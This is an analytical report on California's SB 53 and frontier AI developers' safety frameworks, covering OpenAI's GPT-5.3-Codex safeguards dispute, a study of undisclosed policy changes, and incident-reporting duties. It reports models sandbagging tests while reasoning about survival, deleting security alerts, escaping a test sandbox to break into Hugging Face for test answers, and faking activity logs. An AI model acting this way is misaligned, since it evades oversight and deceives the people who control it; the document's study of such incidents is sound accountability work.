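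The appendix that the clause cites is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists claims that OpenAI can make to show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk from a misaligned model, and one of them is that the model lacks autonomous capability. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to meet the requirement, and OpenAI would have had little reason to list it if models without autonomy were exempt from the start. The appendix calls for evaluations of long-range autonomy to support the claim, and under the framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews such evidence in a Safeguards Report. On OpenAI's reading, the company does not have to produce such a report until it concludes that a model is autonomous.

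The framework's separate table of research subjects also supports the critics' case, though less clearly. Its entry on long-range autonomy requires a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any of the main risk categories, without adding that the model must also be autonomous. By contrast, the entry on models that undermine safeguards refers to "the discovered capability and/or propensity", so the drafters knew how to make a duty depend on a finding. But the column is headed "Potential response", which could mean a response to autonomy once OpenAI has found it. Taken literally, the entry would also have required a misalignment report for every model that OpenAI treated as High for biology, beginning with ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It is unclear whether OpenAI wrote any of these reports.

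OpenAI gave its interpretation in the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High cyber model needs the safeguards, and that it would make its "intended meaning" more explicit in future versions. OpenAI therefore accepts that the clause can be read as the critics read it. On balance, the critics' reading fits the text better, mainly because of the appendix, but OpenAI's explanation of why the requirement exists is plausible.

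OpenAI could also have argued that the requirement never applied, because it had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High only as a precaution. That argument would have been hard to reconcile with the introduction to the system card, where OpenAI wrote that the rating meant "activating the associated safeguards".

### The evidence on autonomy

OpenAI's reading helps it only if GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The spokesperson said the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But in the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. A model may have long-range autonomy without showing it on such proxies.

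Several results in the card suggest considerable autonomy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model before release and found that it was still making meaningful progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, the model had to control a machine through unreliable connections, which took sustained planning and repeated guesswork. OpenAI had not seen any earlier model do this reliably, and called it a sign of stronger "long-horizon control and recovery behaviors".

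In another simulation, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log, used it to enter the alert system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the weakness, the model kept trying similar methods but failed. This is evidence that the model could sometimes defeat monitoring, which is part of the risk that the framework describes. Because OpenAI had told the model to attack the network, the simulation is not evidence that it would act against its developer.

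Other results favour OpenAI. The model failed the simulations that most required it to evade defences, as well as all of Irregular's multi-stage challenges. During Irregular's tests it often gave up or asked for hints, against instructions, and the testers had to restart it, which suggests it was not very autonomous. The Midas Project answered that an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not show that this one lacked the ability.

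A more serious problem for OpenAI is that its definitions of High and of long-range autonomy overlap. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. A model can reach High in cybersecurity in two ways. One is to automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and a model that can do that seems to have long-range autonomy almost by definition. The other, automating the discovery and use of software flaws, implies less independence, but OpenAI wrote that it couldn't rule out either. It therefore assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability but not about its autonomy, even though the evidence on autonomy was at least as uncertain.

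If the safeguards did apply, OpenAI nearly conceded that it lacked them. It had monitored internal use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It wrote that such monitoring neither prevents harm nor protects other safeguards well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal use. The framework would have let OpenAI rely on something else, such as evidence that the model reliably follows instructions, or limits on what it can access. OpenAI reported that its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research also found little covert deception, although the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on tests, in some cases while reasoning about "optimizing for survival". This evidence might have supported a Safeguards Report on misalignment, but OpenAI did not claim to have written one.

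### The same safeguard in July

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an incident that bears on the autonomy question. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for their test environment. They used it to move from machine to machine until they reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to their test. Mission Local, citing an independent report by METR, adds that the agents faked parts of their activity logs. This is very close to the risk in the disputed clause, that a model could get past both the sandbox and the monitoring.

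Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, returned to the February dispute in Nolan (2026), *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*. He said the model behind the attack "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now". The incident shows that waiting for clear proof of autonomy was a risky way to decide when the safeguards should begin, although it involved later models and so is not evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February.

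The legal position had also changed by July. OpenAI's framework under SB 53 was now the Frontier Governance Framework, which has no specific duty to apply misalignment safeguards at a given tier. The July article calls the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment, which was probably right by then but probably wrong in February. California therefore had better evidence of autonomy in July than in February, but no longer had the more useful clause.

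### What California would have to prove

To penalise OpenAI for not following its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, California would have to show that the model was above the compute threshold, that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework at the time, and that OpenAI used the model on a large scale internally after 1 January without the required safeguards. The clause concerns internal use, so the public release on 5 February is not the important event. OpenAI mentions "all internal Codex usage" in the system card, which suggests that staff used its coding models widely, but outsiders cannot tell how many used GPT-5.3-Codex or when they started.

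A court would then have to interpret the clause, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting a framework. The enacted text in AGORA does direct courts to read the law itself liberally to achieve its purposes. One purpose is to let the public know what developers have promised, and a developer could defeat that purpose if courts read its framework according to intentions it never published. Courts also often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, but the same reasoning applies well because OpenAI alone wrote the clause and could have made it clearer.

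The counterargument is that penalising a company for a drafting mistake would teach developers to promise less. This is a real concern, because developers already have an incentive to be vague. It is a weaker excuse here, because OpenAI could easily have amended the clause. SB 53 allowed it to add the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" before using the model widely, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. The note in the system card was not a substitute for an amendment, because OpenAI presented it as an explanation of what the clause had always meant and left the clause unchanged.

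### The ban on misleading statements

California could instead accuse OpenAI of making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable, so sincerely believing an unreasonable claim would not protect OpenAI.

OpenAI's statement about "activating the associated safeguards" and its spokesperson's confidence that the company was complying with SB 53 are both open to challenge. Someone who read only the system card's introduction would have assumed that OpenAI had applied every safeguard for a High cyber model. But later in the same document, OpenAI disclosed how it read the clause, why others might read it differently and why its monitoring fell short. It published this before anyone had complained, which is good evidence that it was not trying to deceive.

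It is less clear whether the statements were reasonable, though a company can reasonably hold a view that a court later rejects. The charge of misleading the public is therefore weaker than the charge of not following the framework, to which good faith is no defence. Good faith could still reduce the penalty on that second charge, which depends on the severity of the violation.

### Penalties and who can sue

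The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. The United States Studies Centre's figure of $10 million does not appear in the enacted text. The penalty applies to a large frontier developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send a document that the law requires;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report an incident that it had to report;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

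Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The Midas Project and Encode can publicise a suspected violation, but neither they nor members of the public can sue OpenAI for it under SB 53. The penalty section does not give the Attorney General power to make a developer apply a missing safeguard or stop using a model.

For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, the maximum penalty is worth about ten minutes of income:

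$1,000,000 ÷ ($50,000,000,000 ÷ 525,600 minutes) ≈ 10.5 minutes

The total fine depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 doesn't specify. Nolan wrote in February that penalties could reach millions of dollars depending on how severe the violation was and how long it lasted. The statute mentions severity but not duration. If the whole episode were one violation, the maximum would be $1 million. If each day without the safeguards were a separate violation, the maximum for the 112 days from 5 February to 27 May would be $112 million, or about 20 hours of revenue at the same rate. Counting a single missing safeguard as one violation seems more natural, because the law doesn't provide for daily penalties. A company of this size has more to fear from publicity and having to hand over its records than from the fine.

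### What the Attorney General did

When the allegation appeared, the office of Attorney General Rob Bonta told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", including new laws on AI transparency and safety. It would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December, Bonta had not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

Bonta did act on the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice announced that he had served a subpoena on OpenAI as part of a formal investigation, and that the department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

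The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes accusations similar to the Midas Project's. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its monitoring and test environments. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it obstructed his investigation by withholding details of incidents. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

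The heading of the complaint lists California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Bonta could still make arguments based on SB 53, because an unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another law. But the older statutes are useful to him because he is asking the court to order changes at OpenAI as well as impose penalties. Under them, he also doesn't have to prove which document was OpenAI's framework or how much compute a model used. SB 53 allows this approach because it preserves the state's remedies under other laws.

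### A similar allegation against Google

The Midas Project made a similar complaint about Google. On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework at the time required a new risk assessment for a material gain in performance. Google loosened the framework two months later.

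According to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update, giving users access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

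The gain was large enough that a new assessment was probably due. But Google's framework did not require it to publish the assessment, so the additional evaluations may have been enough if they were thorough. The case that Google published its transparency report late is stronger. If the Midas Project was right about the underlying model, and that model exceeded the compute threshold, the report was a week late. The project's other complaints are harder to bring under SB 53 because xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 before the law took effect, and the complaint about Anthropic concerned a change to a voluntary policy.

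## How commitments changed and whether developers said so

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification. Anyone who wants to hold a company to its promises needs to know what changed in each revision. Zhu provides the most detailed evidence, finding that developers' own accounts fully identified only 36% of their material changes.

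### The duty to publish a justification

If a large frontier developer makes "a material modification" to its framework, California's Business and Professions Code requires it to publish the new text and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. This gives legal force to a promise many companies had already made in Seoul.

The developer must also review its framework at least once a year, but it doesn't have to publish the review or announce it. If the text stays the same, outsiders can't tell whether the review took place. The requirement to describe how it updates the framework added little, since METR found an update policy in all twelve voluntary policies it compared.

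A justification explains why a framework changed, which is different from listing what changed. Microsoft, for example, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but its February 2026 revision changed this to at least every twelve months. The change log calls this "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". That gives a reason but not the direction of the change, so a reader could easily assume that the discussions had become more frequent.

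California could argue that a developer can't justify a modification without identifying it. This argument is persuasive when a revision changes one or two things, but less so when it changes dozens. The statute refers to a modification to the framework as a whole, so a developer could justify an entire rewrite with one general reason. The developer could also argue that readers can find the details in the new text, but readers would need the old text for comparison, and it may no longer be online.

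The ban on misleading statements helps a little, because a developer that described a weaker safeguard as a stronger one could be misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. It would be harder to bring a case against a developer that did not mention the change.

Europe's code of practice requires slightly more than SB 53. Developers that sign it must provide a changelog stating how and why the framework changed and send each update to the European Union's AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that a vague line about a group of commitments can satisfy both the law and the code.

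### How Zhu classified the changes

Zhu collected the policies of twelve developers and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four pairs from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver.

The unit of the study is a commitment, meaning any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether it writes "must", "will" or only "may". There are 710 of them. Zhu matched each commitment in the earlier version to its counterpart in the later one, then looked for new commitments. A change was material if it affected at least one of six things:

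- what the commitment covers;
- the threshold or event that triggers it;
- who has to act;
- how strongly the company is bound;
- what the company discloses;
- what follows from a result.

Replacing "will" with "may" is therefore material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength is not.

Each change was then classified by what someone would learn from the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, without comparing the two texts. A change is announced if the account shows that the commitment changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without saying how the commitment changed. It is silent if the account mentions neither.

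In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, and announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Zhu counts this change as partly announced because readers could tell that the levels had changed, but not that DeepMind had removed a number from one of them.

The study calculates the share of silent changes in two ways. The strict rate treats partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't:

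strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so only the other eight pairs have a rate. They contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partly announced and 118 silent:

strict rate = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 252 ÷ 392 ≈ 64%

lenient rate = 118 ÷ 392 ≈ 30%

For about a third of the changes, a reader would know roughly where to look but would have to compare the texts to see what was different. The strict rate was highest for commitments on governance, at 78%, and lowest for commitments on which dangers the company tests for, at 46%.

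These rates depend on how finely the text is divided. Zhu also counted sections instead of individual commitments, treating a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it. This lowered the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

### Which way commitments moved

Across all twelve pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Some changes made a commitment stricter in one respect and looser in another, and the study counts these as weakened. Without them the share is 70%.

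The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up 230 of 479 changes, or 48%. Neither percentage can show whether the policies became safer overall, because every commitment counts equally, whether it is a dropped promise to pause training or a new promise to review a document.

Developers were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they were silent about 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned the affected subject about equally often in both cases, but made the direction of the change clear more often when they strengthened a commitment.

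This pattern does not prove that anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu points out that changelog writers may want to promote the new measures they worked on. They may also think of a revision in terms of a few themes and overlook the individual promises that changed under each one.

### Five companies compared

The table covers the latest revision that Zhu traced for each of five companies. All five revisions date from 2026. The second column includes commitments that the company removed or relocated.

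| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | New | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | 56 | 4 | 26 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind, April | 6 | 10 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| Meta, April | 11 | 13 | 57 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% |
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account | No account | No account | None |

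Anthropic and Meta have the same strict rate, but Meta's is much less worrying because about 42 of the 54 changes it did not fully announce were new commitments. At Anthropic, 43 of the 58 such changes weakened commitments.

Google DeepMind has the lowest rate, yet its list of changes fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. Someone who read only that list would have had too favourable an impression of the revision.

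Longer explanations did not necessarily identify a larger share of the changes. Anthropic published about 14,000 words on its February revision, more than any other company in the study published on a single revision, but fully identified only a third of the changes. Across the eight pairs, the strict rate tended to be lower when the account contained more separate items, and this relationship was stronger than the one with length. Eight pairs are too few to be confident in either relationship.

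xAI's silence has the most direct legal consequence. The company's latest revision took effect on 30 June 2026, so a justification was due by about 30 July. Zhu, who finalised the coding rules on 3 September, found none. If xAI was a large frontier developer and the search missed nothing, xAI broke the 30-day rule. This would be easier for California to prove than most violations of SB 53, because it wouldn't need to see the company's internal records or interpret an ambiguous promise.

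A developer can also change a policy without changing its version number. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the version 1.1 file of its policy with one that no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones. Zhu treats this as a material change, though the rates above do not include it. If a large developer did the same today, it would have to publish a justification whether or not it changed the version number.

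### Before and after 1 January 2026

The strict rate was 60% (92 of 153 changes) for the three revisions that developers completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% (160 of 239) for the five they completed afterwards. Zhu warns that these are too few revisions to support a claim about cause.

There is another reason not to read much into the comparison, which is that the 30-day duty probably applied to only two of the five later revisions. Anthropic had declared its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and it is unclear whether SB 53 covers Microsoft or Naver. For Google DeepMind and Meta alone, the rate is:

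(13 + 54) ÷ (27 + 81) = 67 ÷ 108 ≈ 62%

That is almost the same as before the law. Adding xAI's June revision, with all 44 changes counted as silent, would raise the rate to 73%. But Google DeepMind's rate fell from 75% for its September 2025 revision to 48% for its April 2026 revision. The law does not seem to have made developers list their changes more fully, which is unsurprising, since it requires only a justification.

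SB 53 may have had more effect on the content of the commitments. Strengthened commitments outnumbered weakened ones in only three of the twelve pairs: Google DeepMind's and Meta's revisions of April 2026, and xAI's of December 2025, which was made to comply with SB 53. All three companies were adapting a single policy as new legal requirements arrived, so the law may have led them to fill gaps. But the numbers are small, and xAI's next revision weakened more commitments than it strengthened.

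### How far to trust the counts

A Claude model first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu then decided 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45, which led to one correction. The same model repeated the coding three times, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. No other person coded any of the commitments independently. Anthropic, one of the companies studied, makes all of these models.

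The models agreed closely with the author on which changes were material and in which direction they went. They agreed much less on whether a change had been announced, partly announced or not mentioned. On a standard measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the two additional models scored 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

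Re-examining the disputed cases lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. The finding that developers don't fully explain most changes is therefore fairly robust, but the share they don't mention at all is more uncertain. Nobody has done a similar count for other regulated documents, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

### Two other assessments

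Two organisations reached related conclusions by grading the policies. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, scored the same twelve developers on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They scored each criterion from 0% to 100% according to how fully the policy addressed it, and gave vague or optional wording a lower score than a firm commitment.

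Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft 18% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so developers could have improved considerably by copying one another. (G42, an Emirati company whose policy SaferAI had helped to write, came third with 24%.)

These criteria describe an ideal far above what SB 53 requires, so a low score is not evidence of a violation. Most of the scores are also out of date, because by September 2026 all six companies except OpenAI had replaced the text that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

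Two developers revised their policies while the study was under way, and both made some firm promises optional. xAI replaced a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers certain documents. Google DeepMind had promised to update its safety cases, but its revised policy says they "may be updated if deemed necessary". By Zhu's count, 17 of the 27 changes to existing commitments in xAI's revision weakened them, as did 17 of the 23 in Google DeepMind's.

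Stelling and colleagues contrast these revisions with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic explained publicly at length. Zhu found that Anthropic had not fully identified 58 of the 86 changes in that version. SB 53 requires developers to justify changes but not to list them.

In the other assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies using evidence gathered up to 3 June. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. The index concluded that the first four had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI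 risk and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

The evidence for that conclusion is strongest for Anthropic, which in February removed its promise to pause training. For OpenAI, the reviewers pointed to the clause about competitors' safeguards, but that clause dates from April 2025 and left the company's promise to halt development in place. The reviewers considered Google DeepMind's promises effectively void, but in December 2025 METR still counted its policy among the eight with conditions for halting development. Meta removed an instruction to pause but made other parts of its policy stricter.

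By Zhu's coding, developers announced their larger changes more often than their smaller ones. Anthropic announced that it was dropping the promise to pause, OpenAI announced the clause about competitors, and Meta announced its looser rule for high-risk models. KQED's summary of the finding, that companies were "quietly walking back safety commitments", is therefore not quite right. One larger change that Zhu does class as silent is Anthropic's revision of October 2024, which replaced a general commitment to pause with one to reduce interim risk.

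All three assessments found that developers have loosened important commitments and that their thresholds rarely contain numbers an outsider could check. All three also fault Google DeepMind's governance. The company used to name three councils that might review its decisions, then replaced them with an unnamed "governance function". Stelling and colleagues lowered its score for this, Zhu cites it as an example of a weakened commitment, and the Future of Life Institute found it unclear who inside the company could stop a deployment without executive approval.

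This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent investigations would be. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and drew on its evidence, and some of the examples Zhu used to set the coding rules came from Stelling and colleagues.

### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. Under such a rule, Microsoft would have had to state that it had halved the minimum frequency of its discussions.

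Under the proposal, a developer can meet this duty by publishing a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision in the study. Zhu found that the redline for the next revision, version 3.1, marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's accompanying written accounts fully identified only three.

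A redline, however, marks a corrected comma the same way as a deleted safeguard, and Anthropic published nothing that explained whether two of those five changes had made a commitment stronger or weaker. A list would be more useful to readers, but the developer would have to judge which changes were material, and California would have to be willing to challenge that judgement. Developers might also object that accidentally omitting a change from a long list would become a violation. Exempting honest mistakes that the developer promptly corrects would answer most of that objection.

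A simpler rule would require developers to keep every earlier version online. Anyone could then see what had changed within minutes, although judging which edits mattered would still take expertise. In Europe, the AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the code, so it can compare the versions. SB 53 doesn't require developers to send their frameworks to any California agency, so state officials must save each version when it appears or ask the company for it later.

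## Reports to the state, staff protections and outside checks

SB 53 requires developers to publish their frameworks and transparency reports. It also requires two kinds of report that go only to California's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects some employees who report dangers or violations. The public sees almost nothing of how developers carry out these additional duties. The best evidence of how much they require comes from an incident in July 2026.

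### Summaries of risk from internal use

A large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months unless it sets another schedule. If the three months ran from the day the law took effect, the first summaries were due around the end of March 2026. A developer can choose a different schedule without the agency's agreement, although California could argue that a very long interval is unreasonable.

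The duty covers only assessments the developer makes, so a company that made none in a given quarter has nothing to summarise. What the state receives therefore depends largely on the developer's framework. A framework that requires an assessment before every major internal rollout would produce regular summaries, while one like xAI's December framework, which covered the subject in a single sentence, might produce very few.

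The statute doesn't define "internal use". Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a legal blog post, suggested that the term may refer to updates or modifications of a model. A more natural meaning is the company's own use of the model, such as to write code or do research, because the statute's example of a risk from internal use is a model that circumvents oversight. Whether testing an unreleased model counts is less clear. If it doesn't, a developer could leave that testing out of its summaries, even though OpenAI's models escaped at that stage in July.

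These summaries are the most secret documents the law creates. The enacted text in AGORA exempts them from public records requests and requires the agency to restrict them to staff who need to know. It expressly allows the agency to share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but gives no such permission for the summaries. The agency's yearly report, required from 2027, covers only incidents, so nothing the law requires the state to report would reveal that a company had missed every deadline for years.

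Some secrecy is justified because a frank summary might describe weaknesses in a company's monitoring. But the state could publish a list of the companies that filed on time without disclosing anything sensitive. For now, the closest public substitute for the summaries is Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are voluntary and cover some of its internal models.

### What the state set up

The Office of Emergency Services' web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a confidential portal for both kinds of report. The public can also use the portal. The page is undated, so it doesn't show whether the portal was open on 1 January, when the duties began.

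An incident report must give the incident's date, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it was associated with internal use. The page quotes the statute but gives no examples of qualifying incidents, so developers have to judge which ones qualify. The agency must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. It can also designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, which developers could then follow instead.

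The public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The agency may share an individual report with the Legislature and the Governor after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security, so CalMatters overstated the law when it reported that the state will share them. It only has to send them a yearly report, starting on 1 January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Attorney General must write a similar report about disclosures from employees. The statute doesn't separately require either report to appear online.

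Because the law covers so few companies, the first incident report may contain very small numbers. A count of zero could mean either that developers had no critical safety incidents or that they did not report them.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The official print of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

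1. Someone accesses, modifies or steals the weights of a frontier model without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. People lose control of a frontier model, and someone dies or is injured as a result.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

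The first three require actual harm. Legislators added this requirement late, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. As a result, if a foreign government stole the weights of America's most capable model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft to California unless someone was hurt.

The 24-hour rule is weaker than it sounds for the same reason. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that some harm will usually have happened by then, except where a model has deceived its developer. If a developer learned that a customer was about to release a pathogen made with its model's help, it would presumably call the police, but this rule would not require it to.

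*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader concept of dangerous incidents, which includes events that "could have caused harm". Counting near misses lets a regulator learn from them before anyone is hurt, but it produces many more reports. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower approach, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

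Even a clear duty to report depends on the developer noticing the incident. Before the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) recorded that OpenAI described formal response plans with on-call staff, but found no information on a reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's April 2026 safety policy still mentions incidents only in passing.

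### Whether OpenAI had to report the July incident

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test of hacking ability, and the company had switched off its usual cyberattack filters for the test. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using, and 700 of them joined the attack.

KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to tell the state. It wrote that the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and that it "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, reached the same result at a legislative hearing on 10 August, when he said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The statute supports them on three of the four kinds:

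| Kind of incident | What happened in July | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights that causes death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, with no reported harm on a catastrophic scale | Almost certainly not |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | The models escaped, but there was no reported death or injury | No |
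| Deception that subverts the developer's controls | Agents faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking | Arguably |

For the second kind, a catastrophic risk seems to materialise only when more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or losses exceed $1 billion, because the statute defines such a risk by the size of the harm. California could still argue that any harm counts if it comes from an attack that might have been catastrophic.

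KQED's account leaves out the fourth kind, which requires no death, injury or damage. It also overstates the exception for evaluations, which applies only to the fourth kind. A developer would still have to report a death caused by a model that escaped during a test. Even for the fourth kind, the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception aimed at the developer's own controls. OpenAI had designed a test of hacking, and KQED itself noted the difference when it wrote that the models were told to hack but "were not told to leave the building".

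According to Mission Local's account of METR's investigation, the agents falsified records of their own activity. Faking a log is deceptive, although OpenAI could correctly point out that exploiting a software flaw is not deceptive in itself. OpenAI could also answer that hacking involves avoiding detection, so a hacking test with the filters off is designed to elicit deception. That argument would be more convincing if the agents had deceived only the systems they were supposed to attack.

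The last condition, that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", is harder for California to show. The statute gives no baseline for measuring the increase. OpenAI could say that customers never had access to the models without their filters, or that the incident only confirmed abilities OpenAI already knew about. However, the models carried out an unsupervised attack on a real company, and OpenAI itself cited the incident in August when explaining why it had paused some of its work.

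KQED was therefore too confident. California has a reasonable argument that the fourth kind applied, although a court might well disagree about the increase in risk. Snow's statement carries some weight because his agency receives the reports, but he made it before METR published its findings in late August, and a remark at a hearing doesn't bind a court. Still, the Attorney General would find it awkward to seek a penalty for a missing report that the state's own agency had said was unnecessary.

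If a report was due, the deadline is also uncertain. The 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. In the second half of July, OpenAI announced its models' part in the attack, which would put the deadline in the first half of August at the latest. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, and the statute does not specify whether "discovering" means noticing strange behaviour or understanding what it was. The right to file an amended report suggests that developers should not wait until they know everything. Because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

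A report would not have guaranteed a thorough investigation either. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) observes that state laws require developers to report incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. This gap matters when the models have tampered with the logs. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to allow an outside investigation, but the company let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate for only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

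### Which employees the law protects

If a developer fails to file a confidential report, its employees may be the only people able to disclose this. SB 53 protects a "covered employee" who discloses either a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, not proof. The law protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list omits journalists and, more surprisingly, the Office of Emergency Services.

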